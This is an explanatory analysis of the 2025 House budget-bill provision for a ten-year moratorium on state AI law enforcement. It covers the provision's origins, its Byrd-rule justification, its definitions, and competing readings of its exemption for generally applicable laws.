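# The House's 2025 ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and its exemption for generally applicable laws

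## Who wrote the moratorium and why it was in a budget bill

In May 2025, Republicans on the US House Energy and Commerce Committee used a budget bill to propose a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate artificial intelligence. The ban became known as the AI moratorium. Its exemptions included one for certain generally applicable laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI but can apply to it, such as a ban on deceptive business practices. The House passed the bill on May 22, but the Senate removed the moratorium, and no court ever interpreted it.

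Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress usually does this by writing a national rule and forbidding states to depart from it. The moratorium would instead have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws when Congress had no AI statute to replace them. *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, called this kind of preemption uncommon.

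An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a bill on spending, revenue and the debt limit by simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, any senator may object to a provision in such a bill as extraneous. A provision is extraneous if, for instance, it changes neither spending nor revenue, or if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim. The presiding officer rules on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, and senators need 60 votes to set the objection aside. The House has no such rule, so Republicans could pass the moratorium there on their own votes, but in the Senate they needed to argue that it was a budget measure.

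### Where the idea came from

The idea dated from May 2024, when Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that promotes free markets, proposed that Congress declare a "learning period" for AI. He counted over 700 state and federal AI proposals and wanted to hold off much of what they would do. His pause would have applied to the federal government as well as the states. Congress would allow no new general-purpose AI regulator, no licensing schemes, no open-ended liability for algorithms, and no state or local rules that interfered with a national market. He argued that this would give small firms and open-source developers room to grow and give policymakers time to learn which problems needed a law. Thierer also expected exceptions for fields that states have traditionally overseen, including education, insurance and law enforcement, and he stressed that existing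 civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply to AI.

One of his models was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access and from putting multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. That act covered only taxes, and it let states that already taxed internet access continue to do so, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* explains. The House moratorium was broader, covering regulation of every kind and applying to laws already in force.

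On April 3, 2025, Thierer submitted the proposal, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, to the Energy and Commerce Committee's data privacy working group, which had asked for comments on state AI laws. He now counted more than 900 AI bills in three months, compared with 743 in all of 2024. He preferred that Congress preempt the states comprehensively, but he doubted that members could agree on what a federal framework should contain. A moratorium would avoid that disagreement because members would have to agree only on what the states could not do.

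The ten-year figure came up in the Senate a few days before the House text appeared. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, closed a hearing by asking four technology executives whether they would support "a 10-year learning period" for the states or some other form of preemption. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was not sure what such a period meant but that "one federal approach" sounded great to him, and the executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave agreed. Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, traced Cruz's phrase to Thierer. Cruz had opened the hearing by praising the internet tax moratorium, which he said Congress had enacted for ten years. The original term was three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016).

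The House's bipartisan Task Force on AI had already studied preemption and reached a more cautious view. The task force, which had 12 members from each party and was co-chaired by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published its report in December 2024 (DLA Piper, *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework*, 2024). It found both benefits and drawbacks to preemption and recommended a study of state AI laws across industries (Colorado Politics, 2024), but the moratorium's drafters did not wait for one. According to Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, the task force also advised Congress to be precise about definitions and scope if it did preempt state laws (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, 2026, the record of a May 21, 2025 hearing).

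### Who drafted it

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, released the text on Sunday, May 11, and The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) credited him with introducing it. But Guthrie said on May 14 that the language came from Obernolte and members of the Task Force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*. Obernolte also spoke as if he had helped draft it. "We specifically carved out exemptions," he said the following week, as quoted in Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025).

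In his reported remarks, Guthrie did not identify the other Task Force members, say whether any of them were Democrats, or explain what part committee staff played. It is also unclear how closely the House drafters worked with Cruz, who would say only that he was "engaged in ongoing discussions." The dates and vocabulary show that Thierer influenced the idea, but not that he wrote any of the clause. Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill* noted that technology executives had urged Congress a month earlier to pass a federal law that would keep states from making their own rules, but it is unknown whether they contributed to this text.

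### The case for a pause

The drafters' public argument started from the number of state bills. Guthrie's statement for the May 21 hearing, which Rep. John Joyce read on his behalf, put it at over 1,000 since January, with widely varying definitions, requirements and enforcement. The Markup cited a lower count of nearly 600 draft bills, made by the Transparency Coalition, a group that tracks them and favors regulation. Most introduced bills never become law. *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025), written by lawyers at the firm Covington for Inside Global Tech, put the number of state AI laws enacted in 2024 and 2025 in the dozens. That is far lower than either count of bills, although a company selling nationwide would still have to comply with each law that applied to it.

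Guthrie also said in his statement that small businesses and startups would struggle with 50 sets of rules that large companies could afford to navigate. Rep. Laurel Lee of Florida made the same point when the committee debated the text. During that debate, Guthrie added that AI businesses also physically cross state lines, since a data center in one state may draw its power from another.

Privacy law was the obvious precedent. The committee had spent years on a national privacy act, and California's privacy regulator, among others, had resisted federal bills that would override the state's own statute. Once states have their own laws and agencies, a federal law that preempts them has to take something away. A moratorium on AI laws would have kept that problem from growing. Democrats drew a different lesson. Pallone said House Republican leaders had killed the last privacy bill under pressure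 from large technology companies.

### The $500 million

None of these reasons concerned the federal budget. The moratorium was connected to the budget by an appropriation in the same section of the bill. A House Energy and Commerce Committee staff memo, *Full Committee Markup on May 13, 2025* (2025), describes the section's three parts. Subsection (a) gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (b) specified what the department should buy, such as AI replacements for old business systems and automated detection of cyber threats. Subsection (c) was the moratorium. The memo gives no reason for putting the three together. The section also added new spending to a package meant to save money, since the House had instructed the committee to cut the deficit by at least $880 billion over ten years.

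When the committee met, Republicans explained why they had tied the moratorium to the spending. Guthrie said it would "protect the integrity of this project," according to Politico, as cited by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Obernolte called it "a necessary term and condition" of the spending, DLA Piper reported. They argued that the department would be buying AI on the open market, so if state laws raised developers' costs, taxpayers would pay more for the products. Guthrie warned in his statement that some products "might simply never be built." On this reasoning, suspending the state laws would protect the federal investment.

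The moratorium covered state regulation of all AI systems, including those the Commerce Department would never buy, and the department could have spent the $500 million without it, though the prices it paid would depend on its suppliers' costs. Covington's lawyers thought the parliamentarian might well find the budgetary effect merely incidental. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents legislatures of both parties, told the committee that the provision broke the Byrd rule, and Rep. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, called it "a substantive policy, not a financial one." Some lawyers rated its chances higher. Daniel Pietragallo, a former senior assistant attorney general of Colorado, told an IAPP conference that the drafting was "very narrowly tailored to get around any objections." Obernolte thought Republicans had made a "pretty straightforward case" and left the decision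 to the parliamentarian.

### Why ten years

Obernolte told the committee, "No one wants this to go on for ten years." He said the moratorium would apply only until Congress passed its own preemptive law, according to an unsigned summary of the session, *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025). The text had no clause ending the moratorium when such a law passed. A later Congress could have repealed it, but if Congress did nothing, it would have lasted the full ten years.

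The moratorium's ten-year length most likely came from the budget. The $500 million was to remain available until September 30, 2035, and the committee's deficit target covered fiscal years 2025 through 2034. If the moratorium was a condition of spending the money, it made sense for it to last about as long as the money was available. This is an inference from the dates, and Cruz's question to the executives is another possible source, since he had already used the same figure.

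Some people who accepted the principle of preemption still objected to the moratorium's length. Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said that preemption might be appropriate for AI but not for so long. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed his state's broad AI law with misgivings, supported a moratorium of two to four years. The dispute was about whether Congress would act once the states had stopped. Obernolte expected Congress to "get its act together." Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York thought a moratorium would guarantee more inaction and pointed out that Congress had not enacted any of the Task Force's proposals. The internet tax precedent gives the doubters some support, because Congress repeatedly extended that three-year pause and made it permanent in 2016.

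### The votes

The committee met at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, May 13, for a markup, the session at which members debate, amend and vote on a text. It adjourned at 4:17 p.m. the next day. Members debated the moratorium overnight, as part of a communications subtitle that was mostly about radio spectrum auctions. Pallone offered an amendment to strike the moratorium, which he called an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech." Rep. Doris Matsui listed California laws against harms for which she saw no clear federal protection. The unsigned summary lists fifteen Democrats as supporting the amendment. Obernolte, Lee and Guthrie argued against it.

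Pallone's amendment failed by 24 votes to 29, and the committee then approved the communications subtitle, unamended, by 29 to 24. These counts come from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's action sheet, *Full Committee Markup* (2025), which is a better guide than the press accounts because they differ. The news site The Markup reported the result as 30 to 24, which was the vote on the health subtitle later that day.

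On May 16 the House Budget Committee voted down the package, but Republican leaders revived it within days, and the House passed it on May 22 by 215 to 214 with the moratorium included. That margin is a poor measure of support for the moratorium because members were voting on a budget that also cut taxes and Medicaid. The earlier committee vote on Pallone's amendment concerned only the AI provision.

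In February 2026, months after the Senate removed the provision, Obernolte gave a new account of its purpose. *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (Route Fifty, 2026) reported that he told a telecommunications industry conference it had been "a messaging amendment." He said he had never expected it to get out of committee and was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. The message, he said, was that the federal government should go first and define what it preempts as interstate commerce, and the states could then legislate on what remained.

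Obernolte's later account is hard to reconcile with what he told the committee in May 2025, when he said the Commerce Department's spending needed the moratorium as a condition. The moratorium was also never an amendment, since it was in the text that Guthrie released. Obernolte was speaking after a defeat and had reason to play the measure down. But his account does agree with his earlier remark that nobody wanted the full ten years. If it is even partly right, it may help explain why the bill left "generally applicable law" undefined, since people who do not expect their words to become law have less reason to define them.

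## What the text barred and what it exempted

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium as worded in its *Committee Print* (2025). Republicans then revised the wording, and the House passed the new version as section 43201(c) of US Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Both versions open with the bar on enforcement, followed by a "rule of construction" that tells courts how to read the bar and contains the exemptions. Subsection (d) defines the terms.

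### The bar on enforcement

Under the House-passed version, no state "or political subdivision thereof," such as a city, county or school board, could enforce its own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce" for ten years from enactment. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought a school board could no longer forbid students to draft papers with chatbots. His comments appear in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025), which collected experts' views after the House vote.

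The clause barred only enforcement, so legislatures could have kept passing AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought they were unlikely to pass laws that states could not enforce (Cantwell 2025, *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*). The moratorium would not have repealed any laws, so states could have resumed enforcing suspended ones after ten years.

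A lawsuit by a state attorney general is plainly enforcement by a state, but it is less clear whether a suit between private parties is. Brody (2025) argued in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* that the bar covered private suits too, because a state court uses the state's power when it applies state law. He cited *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court applied constitutional limits to a private libel suit. The comparison is reasonable but does not settle the question, because *Sullivan* concerned the reach of the Constitution, while the moratorium's coverage of private suits would depend on what "enforce" means in a statute.

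The bill did not define "regulating," and the moratorium's reach depends on what that word means. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, writing in Hendrix's collection, gave it the dictionary sense of controlling through rules. He argued that privacy, consumer protection and tort law all regulate AI, just as a speed limit regulates cars and scooters without singling out either. On that reading, ordinary state law needed an exemption to survive. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, thought the question was whether a law singles out AI, which would mean that most ordinary state law was never at risk.

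### The definitions

The bill took its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 federal statute. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives set by people. The bill defined an AI model as a software component that uses AI to turn defined inputs into outputs, and an AI system as any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs on AI even in part, so a car with one AI component would count. Chilson conceded that the definition of AI was arguably broad enough to include advanced spreadsheets and databases.

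The third term, "automated decision system," reached further because it did not require AI. A computational process derived from machine learning, "data analytics" or statistical modeling could also qualify if it issued a "simplified output," such as a score, classification or recommendation, that would "materially influence or replace human decision making." A system that calculates credit scores with decades-old statistical methods would qualify. The decision could also be trivial, and Scherer gave scheduling meetings and shipments as examples. California's draft privacy rules at the time covered systems that replace human decision-making, but the House text, as Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *Policy analysis*, also included systems that only influence it.

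Even a moderate reading of the definition covers most software that ranks, scores or recommends. Banks, insurers and employers were using such software long before chatbots. Brody went further and concluded that the definition amounted to "any meaningful use of a computer," reasoning that nearly all computing analyzes data and that any output other than raw machine code is simplified. That reading is too broad because it leaves the word "simplified" with almost no meaning, and a word processor does not ordinarily produce anything like a score or a recommendation.

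### The conditions for exemption

The rule of construction set out three conditions:

- **(i)** The law's "primary purpose and effect" is to make AI easier to deploy. It can do this by removing legal obstacles or otherwise facilitating AI's use, or by streamlining procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement.
- **(ii)** The law places no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposes that requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on comparable non-AI systems.
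- **(iii)** Any fee or bond is reasonable, reflects costs, and treats AI in the same manner as other systems that do comparable things.

The second condition is hard to follow because it exempts a law that "does not impose" a requirement "unless" something else is true. Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of the IAPP, worked through what he called its "double-negative nested exceptions to exceptions." Put positively, a law could meet the condition in any of three ways:

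- It places no substantive requirement on AI.
- It places a requirement on AI that federal law imposes.
- It is a generally applicable law, and it places the same requirement in the same manner on non-AI systems that "provide comparable functions."

The comparable-functions test applied to laws that imposed requirements concerning design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes or fees. The list ended with "or other requirement," so almost any duty would count. A law that made companies liable for harm done through their software would have to pass the test, while a law that only funded a study of AI would not.

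The bill left "generally applicable" undefined, and Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, wrote that all anyone could say for sure was that such a law does not single out AI. He had found no case that did much to clarify what the phrase means for AI preemption. Obernolte said states could still use consumer protection laws that did not target AI specifically, the IAPP reported. The text also required equal treatment with comparable systems that fell outside all three definitions. A broader definition of an automated decision system left fewer systems for comparison, and critics asked what would happen to AI uses with no non-AI equivalent.

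Many state laws are mostly general but have a few provisions specific to AI. By Cantwell's count, the privacy laws of 17 states let consumers opt out of profiling, the automated evaluation of personal traits such as health or reliability. Cantwell expected the moratorium to block these provisions and leave most of each privacy law in force. Frazier and Thierer (2025), who supported a moratorium, agreed in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that AI-specific provisions could be blocked while the rest of the law remained in force. Zweifel-Keegan cautioned that this depended on whether courts could separate the two. The text did not address this, since condition (ii) referred to a "law or regulation" and not to its individual provisions.

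### What changed before the House vote

The revision between the committee and the House floor altered both the bar and the exemptions. The committee's version barred enforcement of laws "regulating" AI, and the House version changed the wording to "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating." Brody thought the extra words made no difference, since "otherwise regulating" would still cover every kind of regulation. But they arguably narrowed the bar, because courts often read a catch-all phrase in light of the specific words before it. On that reading, "otherwise regulating" would cover only laws that restrict AI in some way. This would help a state law that promotes AI more than a ban on deceptive practices, which restricts what a company can do with its software.

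The revisers also added the phrase "entered into interstate commerce", which tied the bar to Congress's constitutional power over commerce between states. Brody doubted that this would limit the bar much, because courts interpret that power broadly and online products rarely stay within one state. Another addition specified that the bar covered a state's own laws, which made it clearer that states could still enforce federal ones. The revisers removed "software" and "application" from the definition of an AI system, but this probably made little difference, since "tool" and "utility" remained.

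The House version made the $500 million available until September 30, 2034, a year less than the committee's draft had allowed. A ten-year moratorium enacted in mid-2025 would therefore have outlasted the money by several months. The two periods matched closely only in the committee's draft, which affects the explanation of the moratorium's length.

The most important addition was an exemption for criminal law, which allowed states to enforce any provision "to the extent that" violating it "carries a criminal penalty." A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the updates followed consultation with consumer protection groups and were important for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material and for preserving criminal penalties for abuses of AI. This explains the criminal exemption but not the new wording on interstate commerce.

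The word "or" separates this exemption from the three conditions, so a criminal provision did not have to meet any of them. The exemption is less clear for provisions that carry both criminal and civil consequences. The phrase "to the extent that" suggests that only the criminal consequences were exempt. Cantwell took it to mean that prosecutors could still bring charges over sexual deepfakes, but victims would lose the right to sue under laws written for AI-generated images. Legislatures could also have used the exemption to get around the moratorium, preserving at least some enforcement of an AI rule by making its violation a misdemeanor.

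### The problem with "and"

Because "and" joins the second and third conditions, a literal reading requires a law to meet all three. An ordinary consumer protection law would fail, since its purpose is to protect buyers and condition (i) required a primary purpose of making AI easier to deploy. Venzke and Brody both read the text this way. On this reading, the exemption would not protect most generally applicable laws, even though it names them.

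The committee's version had the same problem, but worse. It listed four conditions, also joined by "and," because it treated removing obstacles to AI and streamlining procedures as separate items. Read literally, it required a law to have both as its primary purpose. The revisers merged those two items and put "or" between them, but left the other "and" in place. Venzke argued that this suggested a deliberate choice. His argument has some weight, because the revisers had evidently looked at how the items were joined. But they also left an obvious grammatical mistake in the same sentence, which exempts any law "that" and then continues "the primary purpose and effect of which is," so they may have missed the "and" too.

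Many commentators, including Frazier and Thierer, read the conditions as separate exemptions. So did the policy-tracking firm MultiState in *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025). Zweifel-Keegan read the committee's version the same way. Some critics of the moratorium agreed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) described exceptions for "pro-innovation measures" and for generally applicable laws, without suggesting that a law had to be both. Jake Karr of New York University, who called the section "a bad law," thought it would seem to spare general consumer protection, privacy and tort law. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Markup that it was reasonable to think one exception protected state privacy law, but she warned against counting on courts to agree.

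The best argument for separate exemptions is that the literal reading makes the exemption for generally applicable laws almost useless. Few general laws have promoting AI as their main purpose, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless. The exemption would still cover some laws, however. A state law that opened roads to driverless cars and held them to the same insurance rules as every other car could meet all three conditions. Under the literal reading, then, states could enforce laws that promote AI as long as those laws added no special burdens. That policy is coherent but much harsher than the one Obernolte described.

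Replacing "and" with "or" would not have fixed the text because, as Brody pointed out, any law without a fee or bond aimed at technology would then be exempt under condition (iii) alone. That would exempt nearly every state AI law. The commentators who listed separate exemptions cannot have meant this, since they expected the moratorium to block laws such as Colorado's. A more workable version would exempt a law that meets either condition (i) or condition (ii), provided that any fee it charges meets condition (iii). A Senate redraft in June adjusted the paragraphs, and Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, thought this was probably meant to clarify that the fee condition applied to both kinds of exempt law. The redraft shows how later drafters understood the structure, but it is weaker evidence of what the House meant in May.

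Courts could also have saved ordinary laws by holding that they never "regulated" AI in the first place. Frazier and Thierer thought courts might do this through the presumption against preemption, under which courts assume that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers unless its purpose is clear. They acknowledged that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies when a statute expressly preempts state law. The exemption also counts against this reading. If general laws were never covered, the drafters had no need to exempt them, although legislators sometimes add unnecessary exemptions to be safe.

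Some professional readers misread the text. In *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts* (2025), the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposed the provision, quoted condition (i) as if it described the purpose of the moratorium itself, inserting the words "the moratorium" in brackets. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery made a similar mistake in *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*. A court might well have rejected the literal reading, but a company sued under a consumer protection law would have had a serious argument based on the plain words of the statute.

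### Four laws under both readings

The table applies the House-passed text to four kinds of law, assuming that applying a law to AI counts as "regulating" it. In the middle column, a law must meet all three conditions. In the last column, it must meet either condition (i) or condition (ii), and the limit on fees applies either way.

| Law | All three conditions required | Either (i) or (ii) is enough |
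|---|---|---|
| Deceptive-practices act enforced by civil suit | Barred | Exempt |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Barred | Barred |
| Criminal deepfake statute | Exempt because of its criminal penalty | Exempt because of its criminal penalty |
| Law speeding permits for AI | Exempt if it adds no special duties for AI | Exempt |

Suppose a store's chatbot promises refunds that the store never pays, and the state attorney general sues under a general ban on deceptive practices. The ban would apply equally to a recorded telephone message making the same promise, so it meets condition (ii). It also charges no fee. But its purpose has nothing to do with deploying AI, so it fails condition (i). Whether the ban is exempt therefore depends on whether the "and" joining the conditions means that a law must meet all of them. Frazier and Thierer cited this kind of law as one that could still apply to AI.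 If "regulating" covers only laws aimed at AI, as they suggested it might, the suit could proceed without any exemption.

Colorado's AI Act does not qualify for the exemption on either reading. As Cantwell described it in June 2025, the act would require developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, starting on February 1, 2026. It was not written mainly to ease deployment, and its duties apply specifically to AI. The act treats a breach as a violation of the state's consumer protection law, but that would not make the duty itself generally applicable. MultiState expected the moratorium to block laws like Colorado's while leaving general anti-discrimination laws enforceable. If so, Colorado could still have pursued a company for discriminating through AI, but it could not have enforced the act's separate duty of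 reasonable care.

Criminal deepfake laws were the clearest case of an exemption in the House-passed text, but their status was less clear under the committee's version, which had no criminal exemption. Arizona, which had just made it a crime to use a deepfake with intent to defraud or harass, would have had to argue that its law did not regulate AI. MultiState saw room for that argument because many deepfake laws punish people for spreading an image and place no duty on the company whose model produced it. The House revision added a criminal exemption, but states would still have needed the argument to defend civil laws. Montana, for example, lets candidates sue over undisclosed election deepfakes, and Cantwell listed that law among those the moratorium would block.

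A law speeding permits for AI seems the easiest to exempt. If a state gave cities 30 days to decide on applications for AI-guided delivery robots, the law would meet condition (i), and it would also meet condition (ii) if it imposed no duties on the robots. Any application fee would have to reflect costs and match the fee for comparable machines. The readings give different results if the state also requires each robot to have a remote stop switch. That is a design requirement specific to AI, so under the literal reading the law fails condition (ii) despite its purpose. Brody relied on this problem when he argued that the moratorium would block even laws meant to encourage AI. If condition (i) were enough, the law would survive, and states could attach some safety rules to laws that mainly helped AI companies.

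## What the drafters said the exemption would protect

The drafters saw no problem with the exemption. On May 21, 2025, the day before the House vote, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation. It had planned the hearing before Guthrie released the moratorium, but members spent much of the session arguing about the moratorium. Rep. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, predicted ten years of "all kinds of scams." Obernolte told people who thought the moratorium got around consumer protection law to "read the freaking bill," according to the committee's transcript.

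Obernolte said states could go on enforcing a law "as long as your law does not specifically target AI." He said the exemption covered all state consumer protection laws, including those against fraud and deception. "The intent was never to put a moratorium on those," he said, adding that they would certainly apply to AI.

He had said much the same a day earlier, in an interview with Privacy Daily. Forty state attorneys general had just asked Congress to reject the moratorium, and Obernolte called their argument about consumer protection "spurious" because the drafters had exempted "broadly based regulations such as consumer protections." So the test was a considered position. But "all" was too broad even by his own standard, since a breach of Colorado's AI Act also violates the state's consumer protection law.

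### Outcomes, not technology

Two of the hearing's witnesses spelled out the principle behind Obernolte's test, which is that the law should govern harmful outcomes, whatever technology produced them. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said that AI is a technology more than a product or service. Laws on products and services therefore still apply when a company starts using AI. A scammer who uses AI to clone a relative's voice and ask for bail money commits fraud, just as one who imitated the voice without AI would.

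A general law can cover tools that nobody had imagined when the legislature passed it. It also needs no definition of AI, so a company can obey a ban on fraud without working out whether its product counts as AI. Thierer told the subcommittee that state bills defined "artificial intelligence" differently, and that Colorado officials had struggled with terms such as "developer" and "consequential decision." Heather thought the European Union had gone wrong by passing its AI Act without first looking for gaps in existing law. He knew of no gaps the EU had identified in its rules for bringing medical devices or medicines to market.

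Thierer argued that existing law already dealt with AI's harms, citing the law on unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights law, other consumer protections and standards developed by courts. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general, who had said that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context." He said states could still pass new rules under a moratorium if the rules were technology-neutral and did not interfere with interstate commerce. He did not explain what would count as interference, and the exemption contained no condition about interstate commerce.

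Thierer's evidence supports only part of the argument. The Massachusetts statement shows that state law applies to AI when no federal law displaces it, but the wording of the exemption determined whether states could still enforce that law during the moratorium. He also cited a 2023 statement in which federal regulators in the Biden administration affirmed their authority over automated systems, but the moratorium restricted only states and localities.

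The drafters did not claim that existing law covered everything. In his statement to the hearing, Guthrie rejected a "wild-west" approach and praised the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed that Monday. The act requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, whether real or AI-generated, within two days of a victim's request. Guthrie called it a narrow law that filled a gap. At the June 4 hearing, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in the Everyday* (2025), he asked for guardrails "where needed to address gaps in current law."

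Both sides accepted that AI might sometimes need its own law, but they disagreed about who should write it. Under the moratorium, Congress could fill a gap with an AI-specific law, while a state facing the same gap could enforce only a general law or, after the House revision, a criminal one.

A law about outcomes also works only if somebody can trace the outcome to its cause. At the June hearing, Rep. Yvette Clarke of New York said the moratorium would override her city's law on AI bias in hiring, in effect since 2023. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University then described a firm whose résumé-screening software had filtered out women applying for computer science jobs. General discrimination law covers that conduct, as the drafters would have pointed out, but a rejected applicant rarely learns how software ranked her. Ramzanali said that transparency laws exist so people can know when there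 is a problem. The outcomes principle is more convincing for fraud, because victims usually find out they have lost money.

### What the drafters expected states to lose

When Rep. Thomas Kean of New Jersey asked how the moratorium would work in practice, Thierer, who supported it, said it would apply to most rules on algorithmic models and automated decisions, but not to generally applicable laws that covered technology more broadly.

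Colorado's AI Act was their usual example of a state law that the moratorium should block. Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who had voted against the act in the state legislature, read out three criticisms of it and of state-by-state regulation, all from Governor Polis, who had signed it. One was that the act created "a complex compliance regime." Guthrie added that the governors of Connecticut and California had raised concerns about proposed AI laws and that Virginia's had vetoed an AI bill.

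These doubts among governors, several of them Democrats, helped the drafters' case, but there was little evidence of what the state laws would cost. Evans asked Heather for data on the fiscal effect of conflicting state laws. Heather had no figure for government spending. He also doubted that good data existed on the cost of complying with Colorado's act, since most such laws were not yet in force, but he offered an estimate of 330,000 euros for complying with one element of the EU's AI Act.

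In another exchange, a supporter misjudged which laws would survive. Rep. Marc Veasey of Texas raised a *Washington Post* report that New Orleans police had secretly used facial recognition cameras in conflict with a 2022 city ordinance. Heather replied that this sounded like "an enforcement issue, not an AI issue," because the city already had a rule. But the ordinance specifically restricts facial recognition, which runs on AI, so the ordinance fails Obernolte's test. The moratorium also applied to cities as well as states. New Orleans might therefore have lost the power to enforce the rule Heather was relying on, although it could presumably still have ordered its own police to stop.

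### The question about child safety

Evans, who had spent ten years as a police officer, asked Thierer whether states could still keep children safe. He had noticed "about three pages of exceptions" in the bill. In the version approved by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), the rule of construction runs across three pages but fills less than two, and much of it limits what is exempt.

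Thierer answered, "Absolutely." He said states could use technology-neutral policies, then cited the rule of construction, which he described as stating that "the primary purpose, in effect, is to remove legal impediments" to AI.

The clause Thierer cited would not normally protect a child safety law, because it exempts only state laws that promote AI, and child safety laws usually restrict what people or companies may do. He seems to have made the same mistake as the Center for American Progress and read the clause as a statement of the moratorium's own purpose.

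His first answer was better, because a state could use a general law against child abuse whatever software the abuser used, provided the law met the exemption's other terms. A law written specifically for AI-generated images did not have the same protection, because it targeted AI. Rep. Kim Schrier, a pediatrician from Washington, told the hearing that her state's AI task force had made stronger protection against AI-generated child sexual abuse material its first recommendation.

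The version the House passed the next day added the exemption for criminal penalties, partly because of such material. That suggests the drafters were not sure the original exemption was enough. The change did not cover civil rules. If a state had required companion chatbots to remind children regularly that they were talking to software, it could not have enforced that rule without a criminal penalty, because the rule targets AI.

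### What the staff memo left out

Anyone who followed Obernolte's advice and read the bill would have found the exemption, but it is missing from the committee's summary. The majority staff's May 11 memo, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee published for the markup, explains the moratorium in one sentence: no state or political subdivision may enforce "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The memo then lists the terms the bill defines, but it does not mention the rule of construction, which took up most of the moratorium's text.

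A few paragraphs earlier, in its account of the radio spectrum auctions, the memo does describe a rule of construction, one that preserved the existing powers of two federal agencies. The staff may have left out the moratorium's exemption just to save space, since the memo had to summarize a package that ran from oil reserves to Medicaid. But the omission affected how people first heard of the moratorium. IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* quoted the memo's sentence, which reads as a ban without exceptions.

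The omission could also have mattered in court. Judges who find a statute unclear sometimes consult the explanations that legislators gave when they passed it, and this memo would not have helped the states. Obernolte's remarks would have helped them, since he was one of the drafters and spoke plainly about intent. But courts usually give little weight to what one member said at a hearing, and some judges ignore such statements. Thierer was a witness, not a legislator, so his account would have counted for even less.

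### Where Obernolte's test and the text differ

Obernolte's only test was whether a law targets AI. Under the text, the test was whether the law put a substantive requirement on AI and, if a generally applicable law did so, whether it treated comparable non-AI systems in the same manner. If a law can qualify for the exemption without also having been written to promote AI, the two tests often agree. Under both, states could enforce a general ban on deceptive advertising but not Colorado's act. Even on that generous reading, the tests give different answers in several kinds of case.

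The text exempts some state laws that fail Obernolte's test. A law that speeds permits for AI projects fails the test because it targets AI, but the text exempts it. The text also allows requirements that federal law imposes, so a state could have argued for keeping a law that repeated the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty for AI-generated images, even though such a law names AI. Obernolte was answering a question about consumer protection and had no reason to list these exceptions.

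The more important differences involve laws that Obernolte's test would protect but the text might not. Suppose a state applies its ban on unlicensed psychotherapy to a company that sells a chatbot therapist. Obernolte's test lets the state enforce the ban because the ban mentions no technology. The text, however, requires a comparison with non-AI "models and systems" that do comparable things, and the obvious comparison is a human therapist, who is neither a model nor a system. The state could point to an older self-help program that follows a fixed script, or argue that the ban binds the company and places no requirement on the chatbot itself. Either argument might succeed.

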